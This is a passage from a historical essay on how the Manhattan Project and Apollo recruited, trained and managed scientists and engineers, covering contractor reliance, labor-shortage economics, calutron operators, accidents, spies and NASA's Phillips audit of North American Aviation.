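In February 1959 the Canadian government canceled the Avro Arrow, a supersonic fighter, and the manufacturer laid off thousands of workers. Robert Gilruth was then building up the Space Task Group, the NASA unit responsible for putting an American into space. He hired about 25 of Avro's engineers that spring, for a group that had only about 370 people by June. One of them, James Chamberlin, later managed the Gemini program, and another, Owen Maynard, became a leading engineer on the Apollo spacecraft.

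### From 35 engineers to 1,514

The number of scientists and engineers in Gilruth's group increased more than fortyfold by June 1963. The figures come from a history of Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space, but they cover all of the Space Task Group and the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston that it became, not just the people working on Mercury. The totals for June 1961, June 1962, December 1962 and June 1963 exactly match NASA's headcounts for the center.

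According to a separate table in American Spacecraft's history, the number of NASA staff working on Mercury peaked at about 850 in January 1962 and fell to 400 in July 1963. By then, seven out of eight people at the center were working on something else, mainly Gemini and Apollo. Mercury had given several hundred people at the center experience of a spaceflight program before Apollo needed most of its staff.

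Over the whole period, the number of scientists and engineers more than doubled each year on average, but growth was uneven. The number went from 35 to an estimated 175 in the first two months, as the group got started. Excluding those months, average growth was about 62 percent a year. The number rose by 24 percent in 1960, 43 percent in 1961 and 167 percent in 1962, the first full year after Kennedy's decision.

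Their share of the staff fell from 78 to 45 percent, and most of the drop came by the end of 1959, when it stood at 52 percent. After that it fluctuated between 41 and 52 percent, even though the center grew more than sixfold. A new group of engineers presumably needs technicians, clerks and purchasing staff early on, and then needs more of them roughly in proportion as it grows.

### Keeping enough engineers to supervise

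In 1960, NASA employed one scientist or engineer for every two at its contractors. By 1964, the ratio was one to five and a half. Most of the agency's engineers now planned the work, chose contractors and checked the results instead of building things themselves. Some resented this because they had joined to do hands-on engineering.

They also objected on practical grounds that an engineer who had never designed a rocket stage could not easily judge whether someone else's design would work. In April 1962 a committee led by Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, with Webb as a member, made a similar point about the whole government. The committee accepted that agencies needed contractors, but found that contracting had damaged the government's own ability to do research and development. It wanted federal laboratories to keep doing advanced work so that officials could better judge what they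 were buying. It also said that decisions about what work to do, who should do it and at what cost must stay with full-time officials.

At NASA the issue became urgent when von Braun's engineers began taking apart the rocket stages that North American delivered, to look for faults. The inspections nearly halted production, and Webb told von Braun to trust American industry. The two sides settled on what became known as the 10 percent rule, under which NASA would spend a tenth of its funding on keeping expertise in house and checking contractors' work.

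NASA also kept hiring its own staff. In 1962 it took on 8,434 permanent employees and lost 2,831, a turnover of about 1 percent a month. Because turnover was lower than at Hanford or Oak Ridge, NASA's recruiters could focus mostly on growth.

Most of the scientists and engineers NASA hired between 1961 and 1964 already had jobs, according to Levine's figures. In 1961–62, 40 percent came from other parts of the federal government and 32 percent from industry. In 1963–64, 41 percent came from industry and 29 percent from the government. New graduates made up a little over a fifth in both periods.

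### Bellcomm and General Electric

Even so, NASA could not hire enough systems engineers, the people it most needed at headquarters. Their job was to work out what each part of Apollo had to do for the rocket, spacecraft and ground equipment to function as a single system. Robert Seamans, the agency's associate administrator, had planned to do most of this work with NASA's own staff, but he could not recruit people of the quality he wanted or get permission for enough posts.

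Seamans turned to the telephone company AT&T, which set up a subsidiary called Bellcomm in March 1962 to work only for NASA. Bellcomm's staff in Washington wrote specifications for the Apollo office, evaluated proposed experiments, and worked out what data the robotic probes needed to collect about the Moon before anyone landed. NASA had been unable to hire a department like this itself. Bellcomm's work cost about $91 million over ten years.

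General Electric did a larger and more practical job. Its employees tested Apollo's equipment and checked that the parts fitted together at Houston, Huntsville and the launch site in Florida. NASA ordered three sets of automatic equipment for checking the spacecraft and ended up with fourteen. The company also ran a rocket test site in Mississippi. By June 1968 its contract had cost about $670 million.

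NASA barred General Electric (GE) from building major parts of the Apollo rockets and spacecraft, unless the agency's leaders made an exception, so that the company would not be judging its own products. GE could still make much of the checking equipment. One GE official recalled that staff at the Houston center regarded the company's people as spies for headquarters. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA gave Boeing a further contract to verify that the rocket and spacecraft would work together.

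Critics thought NASA was handing over decisions as well as work to contractors. One argued that Bellcomm had effectively supplied the case for lunar orbit rendezvous, the plan in which a small lander goes down to the surface while the main ship stays in orbit around the Moon. Levine rejects this because Gilruth's entire group and much of the rest of NASA had come to favor the plan by the end of 1961, almost three months before Bellcomm had a contract.

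NASA also used contractors for support services such as running tracking stations, programming computers and operating test facilities, and it may have depended on them too heavily. The number of people on these contracts rose from 3,525 in June 1962 to 33,768 in November 1967, when the agency had 34,281 employees of its own. At the end of 1968 Mueller asked his center directors whether they could do without outside engineering support. Gilruth replied that Houston should have had more engineers of its own all along. He wrote that it was very weak in systems engineering and had probably relied too much on Philco, IBM and TRW to run mission control.

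Gilruth accepted that civil servants alone could never have done the work. But his letter shows that growing by contract left some of the knowledge with the contractors. Seven months before the first landing, he expected replacing their engineering support to take several years.

### Who the engineers were

The historian Sylvia Fries interviewed engineers about their lives for NASA's *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* (1992). One of them, Hank Smith, was born in 1934 in Oneonta, a small railroad city in New York State. His father worked in the railroad's repair shops. Smith left a two-year technical college to train as a Navy pilot, then studied civil engineering in Florida on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education.

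Smith graduated in 1962 and took a job with the Army Corps of Engineers, which was designing NASA's launch center. In July 1963 the Corps moved two or three hundred people, including Smith, to a new office near the site. By March 1964, at the age of 29 or 30, he was working for NASA. He was one of the many engineers who came to NASA from another federal agency, and he had already been working on NASA's buildings while at the Corps.

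Paul Dussault took a less direct route. Born in Chicago in 1932, he skipped a day of high school most weeks, after working out how many absences he was allowed before he would fail automatically. He served as an Army paratrooper during the Korean War and then worked for a meatpacking company. The University of Illinois admitted students regardless of grades, so he went there and chose aeronautical engineering because he liked airplanes. He was studying the theory of orbits when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957.

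Three years later Dussault ran out of money halfway through a master's degree in California and found a job at NASA's center in Huntsville. He soon left, and later worked at Lockheed, where he helped prepare a handbook on interplanetary flight under a contract from the same center. He then joined another part of NASA. Someone counting the workforce would have recorded him first as a civil servant, then as a contractor's employee, then as a civil servant again, although he was doing much the same kind of work each time.

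George Sieger, who worked in mission operations in Houston during Apollo, grew up in his mother's boarding house in Toledo, Ohio. Soldiers who had stayed there sent him balsa wood and aircraft recognition manuals, and he became absorbed in flying. Sieger, Smith and Dussault were all fascinated by aircraft or machines as boys, and none came from a wealthy family. Smith and Dussault had both served in the armed forces before they finished their degrees. Three people are too few to represent 90,000, and because Fries's subjects were NASA's own engineers, we can learn little from their stories about the far larger number at the contractors.

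### The universities

Dussault finished his doctorate at Stanford in the late 1960s with the help of a NASA fellowship. NASA's main program of this kind was the Sustaining University Program, which paid for doctoral students, new campus laboratories and interdisciplinary research. By mid-1962, NASA had assigned it 32 staff positions. About 100 students at ten universities took up the first fellowships that autumn, and the program eventually supported about 5,000 students.

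The fellowships lasted up to three years. A student who began in September 1962 and used all three years would have been ready for a job in the summer of 1965, just as contractors' employment on NASA work peaked. The larger groups of students who followed finished later, and between 1966 and 1968 the number of scientists and engineers working for NASA and its contractors fell by 29 percent.

The first fellows could have helped with the final four years of Apollo, but they came too late for the expansion, which NASA had to staff with people who were already trained. Universities also did a small share of the work directly. Excluding the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, universities and nonprofit organizations employed about 3 percent of NASA's scientists and engineers in 1965, or around 2,700 people.

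## Did the programs train new people or take them from other work?

Both programs took most of their scientists and engineers from other work, because training new ones would have taken too long. Physicists in the 1940s typically received a doctorate about six years after finishing college, according to *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists* (Blank and Stigler, 1957). At that pace, someone who finished college in June 1940 would have received a doctorate in 1946, after the war, and someone who finished in 1961, when Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, would have received one in 1967. The number of new graduates available to each program depended on choices that students and universities had made years earlier.

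### How many physicists there were

The United States had few physicists in 1940. Blank and Stigler put the number of living physics PhDs in the country at about 3,500 in 1951, and the 1950 census counted 11,520 physicists at all levels of training. The numbers for 1940 must have been lower, because universities trained new physicists very quickly after the war. A rough guess for 1940 is between 2,000 and 3,000 physicists with doctorates.

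The bomb project's contractors employed about 8,700 laboratory and research staff in the spring of 1945. Even if every American with a physics doctorate had joined, they would have filled at most about a third of those posts. The rest had to go to chemists, engineers, technicians and people who had not finished their training.

The project could not have recruited every physicist, because many were already doing other war research. Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists by October 1941. That was two months before Pearl Harbor, and the Army did not set up the Manhattan District until the following summer. Some of these people were already working on fission, but many were working on radar. The Radiation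 Laboratory at MIT, the center of radar research, employed more than 4,000 people at its peak.

Bush's office meant to use people where they already worked. It preferred contractors that needed the fewest new staff, and it asked leading companies to move their best men from company problems to the government's, at cost. Several companies refused to sign at first because a clause let the government decide who would own any inventions, and the office had to rewrite it.

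Senior people were hard to recruit from neighboring fields, at least in peacetime. Blank and Stigler found that 89 percent of physicists with a doctorate had earned it in physics. In the national registers of 1951, only 34 people with mathematics doctorates were working as physicists. People with less training moved between fields more freely, and 17 percent of physicists whose highest degree was a bachelor's had earned it in engineering.

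### What the universities lost

Blank and Stigler also recorded how many physics and mathematics teachers at 21 colleges and universities held doctorates. They were studying the demand for teachers, but their figures also show some of what happened to physics departments during the war.

| Share of teachers with a doctorate | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, state universities | 78% | 65% | 85% |
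| Physics, private universities | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Physics, liberal arts colleges | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Mathematics, state universities | 67% | 79% | 74% |
| Mathematics, private universities | 73% | 67% | 59% |
| Mathematics, liberal arts colleges | 68% | 67% | 64% |

At the liberal arts colleges, the share of physics teachers with doctorates fell by 18 percentage points in five years, while the share in mathematics hardly changed. We would expect this if war laboratories were taking the best-qualified physicists. But the data cover only seven institutions of each type, and Blank and Stigler attributed the decline over the whole decade to growing enrollments. Either way, many physics students in 1945 had less qualified teachers.

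Doctoral training suffered more, and Blank and Stigler describe a "virtual suspension" of advanced training during the 1940s. The physical sciences and engineering accounted for 10.8 percent of American doctorates in the late 1930s and 8.6 percent in the first half of the 1940s. Graduate students who left for war laboratories were useful immediately, but their departure meant fewer new PhDs a few years later.

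The shortage of teachers became obvious when veterans enrolled in universities in large numbers. California's colleges had 7,802 instructors in 1946 and needed at least 5,820 more, according to the Cornell Alumni Magazine. Many professors who had served in the armed forces chose not to return to teaching because salaries were low and the economy was booming.

Kaiser (2012) calculates in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. At the growth rate of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. The war had presumably interrupted the studies of some of these new physicists, so the rebound partly made up for lost years.

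The war laboratories also taught people things that a university could not. Gross and Sampat think the experience trained a generation of researchers and research managers for the Cold War. In a later paper, *America, Jump-started* (2023), they found that wartime research contracts helped create technology clusters around the country, with higher employment in high-tech industries until at least the 1970s. These gains came too late to help the wartime programs.

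### Short courses

The government trained many people during the war, but not as scientists. The U.S. Office of Education paid colleges to run free short courses for war industry, first in engineering and later also in chemistry, physics and production supervision. About 450,000 people enrolled in 1941–42, at a cost of roughly $20 million, or $44 each. By the summer of 1945, total enrollment was close to 1.8 million.

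The U.S. Office of Education's wartime bulletin *Engineering, Science, and Management War Training* explains how the courses worked. Colleges surveyed nearby industries to find out which jobs were hard to fill, designed courses for those jobs, and sent the plans to Washington for approval. Courses lasted from a few weeks to several months, and many met in the evening so that people could keep working. Most required only a high school education. The subjects ranged from engineering drawing to the X-ray analysis of metals.

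According to the bulletin, the courses were no substitute for a degree, since nobody could compress four years of study into a few months. They could prepare someone for one part of an engineer's job, such as making drawings or supervising a production line, and so leave the engineer free for the rest. This works well when an employer can divide a job into pieces and describe each piece to a college. Los Alamos could not easily have described a theoretical physicist's work in this way, even without the secrecy.

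### The engineers of the 1960s

NASA drew on a much larger and growing pool of scientists and engineers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reports that scientists and engineers in research and development rose from about 0.3 percent of the American labor force in 1950 to about 0.8 percent in the late 1960s. The labor force was 65 million in 1950 and 76 million in 1963, so these shares imply about 200,000 people in 1950 and 600,000 in the late 1960s. The number in 1960 was probably about 400,000.

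In June 1960, NASA and its contractors employed 10,800 scientists and engineers, less than 3 percent of that pool. By June 1966 they employed 91,700, or about 15 percent of the larger pool. The true share was probably somewhat lower, because NASA's count includes engineers who did no research.

The supply of trained scientists and engineers was growing, but more slowly than NASA's demand for them. Kaiser reports that 45,000 Americans had doctorates in science or engineering in 1950 and 106,000 did in 1963, which is growth of almost 7 percent a year. NASA's scientific and engineering workforce, most of whom presumably had no doctorate, grew by more than 40 percent a year between 1960 and 1966. Most of the people who made up the difference had to come from other employers, as they did in NASA's own hiring.

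How much those other employers lost depended on what the engineers had been doing. Boeing's Lunar Orbiter team came partly from military projects that were ending, so moving them did the country little harm. An engineer who left a healthy civilian project left that project short of staff. NASA's employment figures don't distinguish between these cases, but salaries give some indication of how scarce engineers were.

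### How a shortage can last for years

Employers complained of a shortage of scientists and engineers for much of the 1950s. In a simple market, they would raise pay until they filled their vacancies. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) instead models the market for engineers and scientists as one in which demand keeps growing while pay is still catching up. A companion paper, *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), gives the mathematics for several connected professions.

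For a single profession, the model needs three numbers. Let *e* be the number of extra posts that employers create each year at any given salary. Let *m* be the number of vacancies that disappear when pay rises by one dollar, because more people come forward and employers drop some posts. Let *k* be the speed at which pay responds, in dollars a year for each vacancy. If *X* is the number of vacancies, pay rises by *kX* dollars a year, and vacancies change by

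*dX/dt* = *e* − *mkX*.

Starting from zero, vacancies grow until they reach *e*/(*mk*) and then stay there. Suppose that employers create 200 extra posts a year, that a $100 raise removes 50 vacancies, and that pay rises by $100 a year for every 200 vacancies. The shortage will settle at 800 vacancies, because pay will then rise by $400 a year, which removes 200 vacancies, as many as new demand creates. Employers will be right to complain every year that they can't find engineers, even though salaries keep rising.

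A labor shortage is larger when demand grows faster or pay responds more slowly. Wartime wage controls slowed pay increases, which is one reason the Manhattan Project had to borrow electricians.

In Arrow's version with several professions, a shortage in one spreads to others. If physicists become expensive, employers hire engineers to do some of their work. If theoretical mathematicians become expensive, employers use more computing instead, and need more electrical engineers to build the machines. Pay eventually rises in all the connected professions, including those where demand had not initially grown.

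Not everyone agreed that there was a shortage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* pointed out in September 1958 that the country was in a recession and that some engineers had lost their jobs. Blank and Stigler had found that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to those of doctors, dentists, lawyers and factory workers, according to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a work hostile to government planning of science. A shortage throughout that period should have raised engineers' relative pay. The finding is strong evidence against a shortage lasting from 1939 to the mid-1950s, but it doesn't rule out shorter ones, such as during the war or a sudden military buildup.

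### How much of the money goes into pay

A sudden increase in a research budget can raise salaries without producing much more research. Romer explains that if researchers' pay is the only cost, spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. When the number of researchers cannot change, all the extra money goes into pay.

A hypothetical program has a budget of $10 million and employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each. Its budget then rises by 10 percent, to $11 million.

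| Rise in pay | New salary | Researchers the program can afford |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 110 |
| 2.5% | $102,500 | 107 |
| 5% | $105,000 | 105 |
| 10% | $110,000 | 100 |

If pay rises 5 percent, the program gets about half the extra researchers it expected. Even those researchers may have come from another laboratory, in which case the country has no more researchers than before.

The best-known estimate of how much pay rises comes from Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*. Goolsbee compared scientific workers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a government survey of American households, with changes in federal research spending. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Between 1980 and 1984, during a military buildup, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as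 a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent.

The differences between engineering fields make the result more convincing. Forbes ASAP says that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the military wanted. Pay did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense. A general boom in engineers' pay would probably have affected both groups.

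If a 10 percent budget increase raised pay in the same proportion as it did for physicists, pay would rise by 5.6 percent and the program in the table could hire only four more researchers. Goolsbee's overall correction is smaller, presumably because physicists' pay responded unusually strongly and because research budgets also cover things other than salaries. He concludes that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high, so an expected gain of 10 percent would actually be about 7 percent.

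Forbes ASAP says that most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee's own summary says only that a significant fraction did. He adds that private companies lose out because they have to match the higher pay without receiving any of the government's money.

The estimate is useful but indirect evidence about Apollo, because Goolsbee's data begin in 1968, when the space workforce was already shrinking. The effect on pay could have been larger in the 1960s, because NASA's expansion was much more sudden than the military buildup of the early 1980s, or smaller, because the stock of engineers was growing faster. The same effect would occur in alignment research wherever funders and AI companies compete for the same people.

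Higher pay can attract more people into a profession later, so it is not necessarily wasted. Freeman's review of estimates, *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply of Educated Labor*, found that a 10 percent rise in pay goes with a 20 to 30 percent rise in the number of people entering a specific profession. Public research can also succeed in the long run despite a short-term squeeze. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found that increases in nondefense research budgets eventually led to more innovation and higher business productivity, and they estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent over the postwar period. Both benefits take time to arrive, which matters to a program with a deadline.

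### Graduates who arrived after the jobs had gone

Students often have little information to guide them. Romer had an assistant start applying to 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering, and none told him what its graduates earned. Seven of ten leading business schools included this information in their first packet. Romer also thinks universities are slow to expand popular science courses because doing so would upset the balance between departments.

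Foreign students responded more strongly than Americans did. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose from 4,500 to 9,000 for noncitizens and from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens. A country can therefore expand its research workforce by recruiting abroad, as NASA did on a small scale when it hired the Avro engineers from Canada.

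The delay in training can turn a shortage of workers into a glut. Economists usually explain this with the cobweb model. High pay attracts many students to a field at once. When they graduate years later, there may be too many of them, and pay falls. The next group of students then avoids the field, which can lead to another shortage. The labor economist Richard Freeman studied these cycles in physics from 1948 to 1975 in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975).

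Kaiser accepts that the cobweb model has worked well for many occupations, but points out that neither it nor its refinements have ever accurately predicted supply and demand for American scientists and engineers. He instead compares physics to a speculative bubble, in which excitement feeds on itself. In the 1950s, officials and journalists repeated that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The reports behind this figure contained many warnings about it, and their tables showed that the United States was ahead by two to one in physics.

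After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education. It paid for 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when the country was producing only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The number of American universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 78 in 1960 to 148 in 1970. In Britain, physics doctorates grew only as fast as those in other subjects.

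A student inspired by Sputnik who entered college in the fall of 1958 would have graduated in 1962 and finished a physics doctorate in about 1968. That year, young physicists registered with the American Institute of Physics's placement service outnumbered the advertised jobs by almost four to one. In 1971 the service had 1,053 job seekers and 53 jobs. The number of new physics doctorates peaked that year and had fallen by 47 percent by 1980.

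Demand for physicists had depended heavily on the military, which provided 98 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1954, according to *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). When the government cut spending on defense and education around 1970, it reduced both the number of jobs for physicists and the money to train more of them.

The figure of 1,053 people for 53 jobs makes the collapse look worse than it was. Gruner, an official at the National Science Foundation, warned in *Why There Is a Job Shortage* (June 1970) that anxiety exaggerates a shortage of academic jobs, because universities hold back offers while they wait to see what will happen and worried applicants apply everywhere. Gruner expected physicists to end up in unfamiliar jobs rather than unemployed.

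His own calculation was still discouraging. American universities would award about 6,500 physics doctorates between 1968 and 1973. On generous assumptions, new teaching posts and the replacement of physicists who died or retired would provide 3,700 jobs. The other 2,800 people would need new jobs outside college teaching, but at most 2,300 such jobs had been created in the previous five years, when research budgets were growing quickly.

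Part of the trouble was that physics had grown so fast. Most physicists were young, so Gruner expected only about 650 of those with doctorates to die or retire in the five years, one for every ten new PhDs. When a field has just grown several-fold, very few people retire from it, so newcomers can find work there only if it keeps growing.

Gruner was equally worried about an overreaction. Students entering graduate school in 1970 would look for jobs in the second half of the decade, when he thought demand might have recovered. He wrote that sharply cutting the number of graduate places would have been wise four or five years earlier, but doing it in 1970 could bring back the shortage by the late 1970s.

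## Did the quality of the work hold up?

Both programs reached their goals, but a program can succeed despite a good deal of bad work. Quality here includes the skill of the people hired, the soundness of what they made, and the safety and secrecy of the work. A program could do well on one and badly on another. Los Alamos, for example, had some of the world's best physicists, but at least one of them was spying for the Soviet Union.

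The evidence is uneven. Nobody systematically tested the recruits' skill, so what we know about it comes mostly from their supervisors' memories. The evidence about the products is better, because the bombs exploded, the rockets flew, and NASA audited one of its largest contractors during a difficult period. Both programs recorded deaths, although they were counting their own accidents. The evidence on secrecy is the weakest, since a list of known spies leaves out anyone who was never caught.

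### Turning a physicist's job into an operator's

Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, separated uranium with machines called calutrons. A magnet bent a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms curved more tightly and landed in their own container. An operator at a control panel had to keep adjusting the beam. At Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, which had invented the calutron, only people with a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering had done this job. Robert Livingston, who moved from Berkeley to work for Tennessee Eastman, called it "more or less an act of faith" that the company would find people to run the panels, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

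The plant needed about 2,500 panel operators, out of a workforce that peaked at 22,000, according to the National Park Service. Tennessee Eastman could not find enough people with degrees, so it hired young women, many of them just out of high school. Their training left out the physics. Gladys Owens, one of the operators, recalled a man telling her class that he could explain how to do the job but not what they would be doing.

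Experts still did the hardest part. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says that about 200 of its people had moved to Oak Ridge by 1944, roughly one for every dozen operators. Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they understood how it behaved, then handed it over to operators, who turned knobs until the meters showed the right numbers. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an operator named Hansard described recording some readings every half hour and others every hour, and getting help from a supervisor after trying and failing to get a temperature right.

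Engineers also adapted the instruments to the operators. As the uranium going into the machines grew purer, the correct meter reading would normally have changed. To keep it the same, the engineers fitted the meters with shunts, resistors that carry part of the current around a meter. If purer uranium doubled the current, for example, a new shunt could halve the share passing through the meter, returning the needle to its usual mark. George Banic, who worked on the machines, said the operators didn't know how pure the material was and didn't need to. As the process stabilized, one person could watch two, three or four panels.

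### Did the operators beat the scientists?

The best-known story about these women is that they produced more than Lawrence's PhD scientists. It comes from Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves and had feared that the plant would need hundreds or even thousands of PhDs. In his account, quoted in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025), Lawrence thought he was crazy when he told him this, but they checked and Nichols was right. Lawrence said the scientists weren't trying, so Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more. Nichols thought this was because the women had been trained like soldiers, while the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of a dial.

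The known versions of the contest lead back to Nichols, and the account gives no date, output figures or number of machines, though the Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018) presents it as established fact. Nichols was not a neutral witness either, because a story in which trained workers beat PhDs would have suited his view of how the project should run. In a 1965 interview with the journalist Stephane Groueff, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalled that the scientists had thought they were ready to build plants when they were not.

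The comparison that started the argument may also have been unfair. By Nichols's own account, Lawrence's scientists ran each unit when it was new. New machines presumably gave more trouble, so the scientists would have produced less uranium however well they ran them. Nichols did not say whether the two sides had similar machines in the contest itself.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that people with a few weeks or months of training could do this job well once others had redesigned it. Livingston, who came from the scientists' side, also said that the women ran the process with rather little supervision, and the plant delivered the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. But the women weren't interchangeable with physicists. The scientists who chased small fluctuations were slow operators, but somebody had to study the machines before there were any target readings to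 hold.

The plant's worst early failure came from faulty equipment delivered by an experienced industrial supplier, and even careful operators could not have made up for it. In late 1943 the magnet coils began to short out. Groves ordered one magnet broken open, and workers found handfuls of rust inside. The manufacturer had also wound the coils too tightly. The project had to tear down the installation, send the magnets back to the factory for cleaning and rewinding, and set strict new standards of cleanliness.

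### Designing the bomb

A job can be simplified in this way only if somebody already knows the correct reading, so the method may not work for much of alignment research. It was certainly no use for the central problem at Los Alamos. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel, forming a mass large enough to explode. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group tested the first plutonium made in a reactor. It gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny cyclotron-made samples they had studied before.

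The cause was plutonium-240, an isotope that forms when plutonium stays in a reactor and whose atoms often split on their own. The neutrons they release would start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still coming together, blowing the bomb apart with little force. No gun could bring the pieces together fast enough to prevent this. In July Oppenheimer gave up on the gun design for plutonium, although it still worked for uranium.

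The alternative was implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium inward from all sides at once. If one part of the shell goes off slightly early, the ball loses its shape and the bomb fails. A small group had been studying the idea since 1943. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around it and put the physicist Robert Bacher and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert from Harvard, each in charge of a new division. The first full test, in July 1945, succeeded.

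This is good evidence of the design group's ability, because its members found a fatal flaw by measurement before anyone had built a bomb around it, then solved a much harder problem within a year. Recruiters had picked the group's leading scientists individually, and many of these scientists already knew one another's work. But Los Alamos also used staff who had been assigned quickly, where a job allowed it. Soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment did much of the casting and machining of the explosives, to specifications that the designers kept revising.

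### Accidents

Most deaths on the Manhattan Project were construction accidents. Between 1943 and 1945, 62 workers died at Hanford and Oak Ridge, 54 of them in construction, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project*. Another 3,879 suffered disabling injuries. The project claimed that injury rates at the two sites were 62 percent below those in private industry.

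Wellerstein (2015), in *How to die at Los Alamos*, puts the chance of dying at these two sites at about one in ten thousand, counting everyone who worked there. But turnover was so high that many stayed only a few months. Someone who worked there for a full year probably ran a higher risk.

Wellerstein also found the Army's list of all 24 fatal accidents at Los Alamos from early 1943 to September 1946. They are sorted by cause below.

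| Cause of death at Los Alamos | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Construction and heavy machinery | 7 |
| Road vehicles | 6 |
| Scientific experiments | 3 |
| Drinking wine mixed with antifreeze | 3 |
| Other (a fall, a shooting, a drowning, a riding accident, a drug overdose) | 5 |

The three people who died in experiments were all scientists, and all three accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender. Harry Daghlian, who died at 24, had not finished his doctorate when he joined the project. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*, he was working alone on August 21, 1945, when an accident with a plutonium core set off a brief chain reaction and gave him a fatal dose of radiation.

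Nine months later the same core killed Louis Slotin, one of the laboratory's experts on this work. He was holding two parts of the assembly apart with a screwdriver, and it slipped. Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, concludes from witnesses' accounts that Slotin was giving colleagues a loosely planned demonstration, and suspects that the audience made a mistake more likely. The third person to die was Joshua Schwartz, aged 21. He and two other scientists had instructions to trace air currents with balloons or other nonflammable equipment, but they used smoke bombs, one of which exploded. The investigators blamed inadequate supervision.

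Inexperience might explain Daghlian's death and Schwartz's, but not Slotin's. Wartime urgency doesn't explain any of them well. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but Slotin's shows that hiring only experts would not have removed the danger.

The list leaves out illnesses that developed later. Emily Strasser, a reader of Wellerstein's article, quoted a memo of July 26, 1945, in which project officials discussed moving workers out of jobs that exposed them to occupational disease. They worried that the moves would make other workers suspicious, and that morale would collapse if people learned their health might be permanently damaged. Low accident rates are therefore only partial evidence that the work was safe.

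### Spies

At least three people on the technical staff at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union information about the implosion bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born theoretical physicist who arrived with the British team in 1944. Theodore Hall was a physicist the project had recruited from Harvard at 18. David Greenglass was a machinist in the Special Engineer Detachment who worked in a shop that made molds for the shaped explosives. In 1945 he gave a courier sketches of the molds. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

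Project security did not catch the spies Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall during the war. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and the FBI arrested Greenglass that year. Hall never faced charges, and his role became widely known only in the 1990s. The laboratory may have had other spies whom nobody has identified.

It is hard to say how far rapid recruitment was to blame for the spying. Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League, and a slower background check might have found this. Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany, but the Americans relied on British assurances about him, so his case reflects trust between allies more than hurried hiring. Fuchs and Hall were also very good physicists, so recruiters who selected purely for ability would have wanted both.

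### The Phillips review

The best evidence about the quality of Apollo's work comes from an audit. North American Aviation was building the second stage of the Saturn V, as well as the command module, in which the astronauts traveled, and the service module, which carried the main engine and supplies. By late 1965 both the rocket stage and the spacecraft were behind schedule and over budget. Apollo's director, General Phillips, took a team to audit the company's Space and Information Systems Division from November 22 to December 6.

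In the *Phillips Report*, the notes he sent to the company's president that month, Phillips (1965) wrote that he could find no substantial basis for confidence in the company's future performance. The company had rescheduled one test article for the rocket stage five times, delaying it by more than a year in total. Its cost estimate for ten stages had more than tripled even though NASA had cut some of the hardware. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew was more than a year late.

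Phillips also criticized workmanship. Inspectors kept sending parts back for rework, and NASA's inspectors caught many faults that the company's own had missed. He blamed this partly on the engineers, who kept changing the designs and released drawings late, incomplete or wrong, so the factory could not plan its work properly.

Phillips thought the division was overstaffed and that the work "can be done, and done better, with fewer people." Each department set its own tasks, schedule and budget, and the managers responsible for the spacecraft and the rocket stage controlled less than half of the labor that went into them. Cost estimates were therefore the sum of what each department wanted to do, whether or not Apollo needed it. Phillips wanted the company to decide what the programs required and who was responsible for it, and to assign people accordingly, rather than cut staff by a fixed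 percentage.

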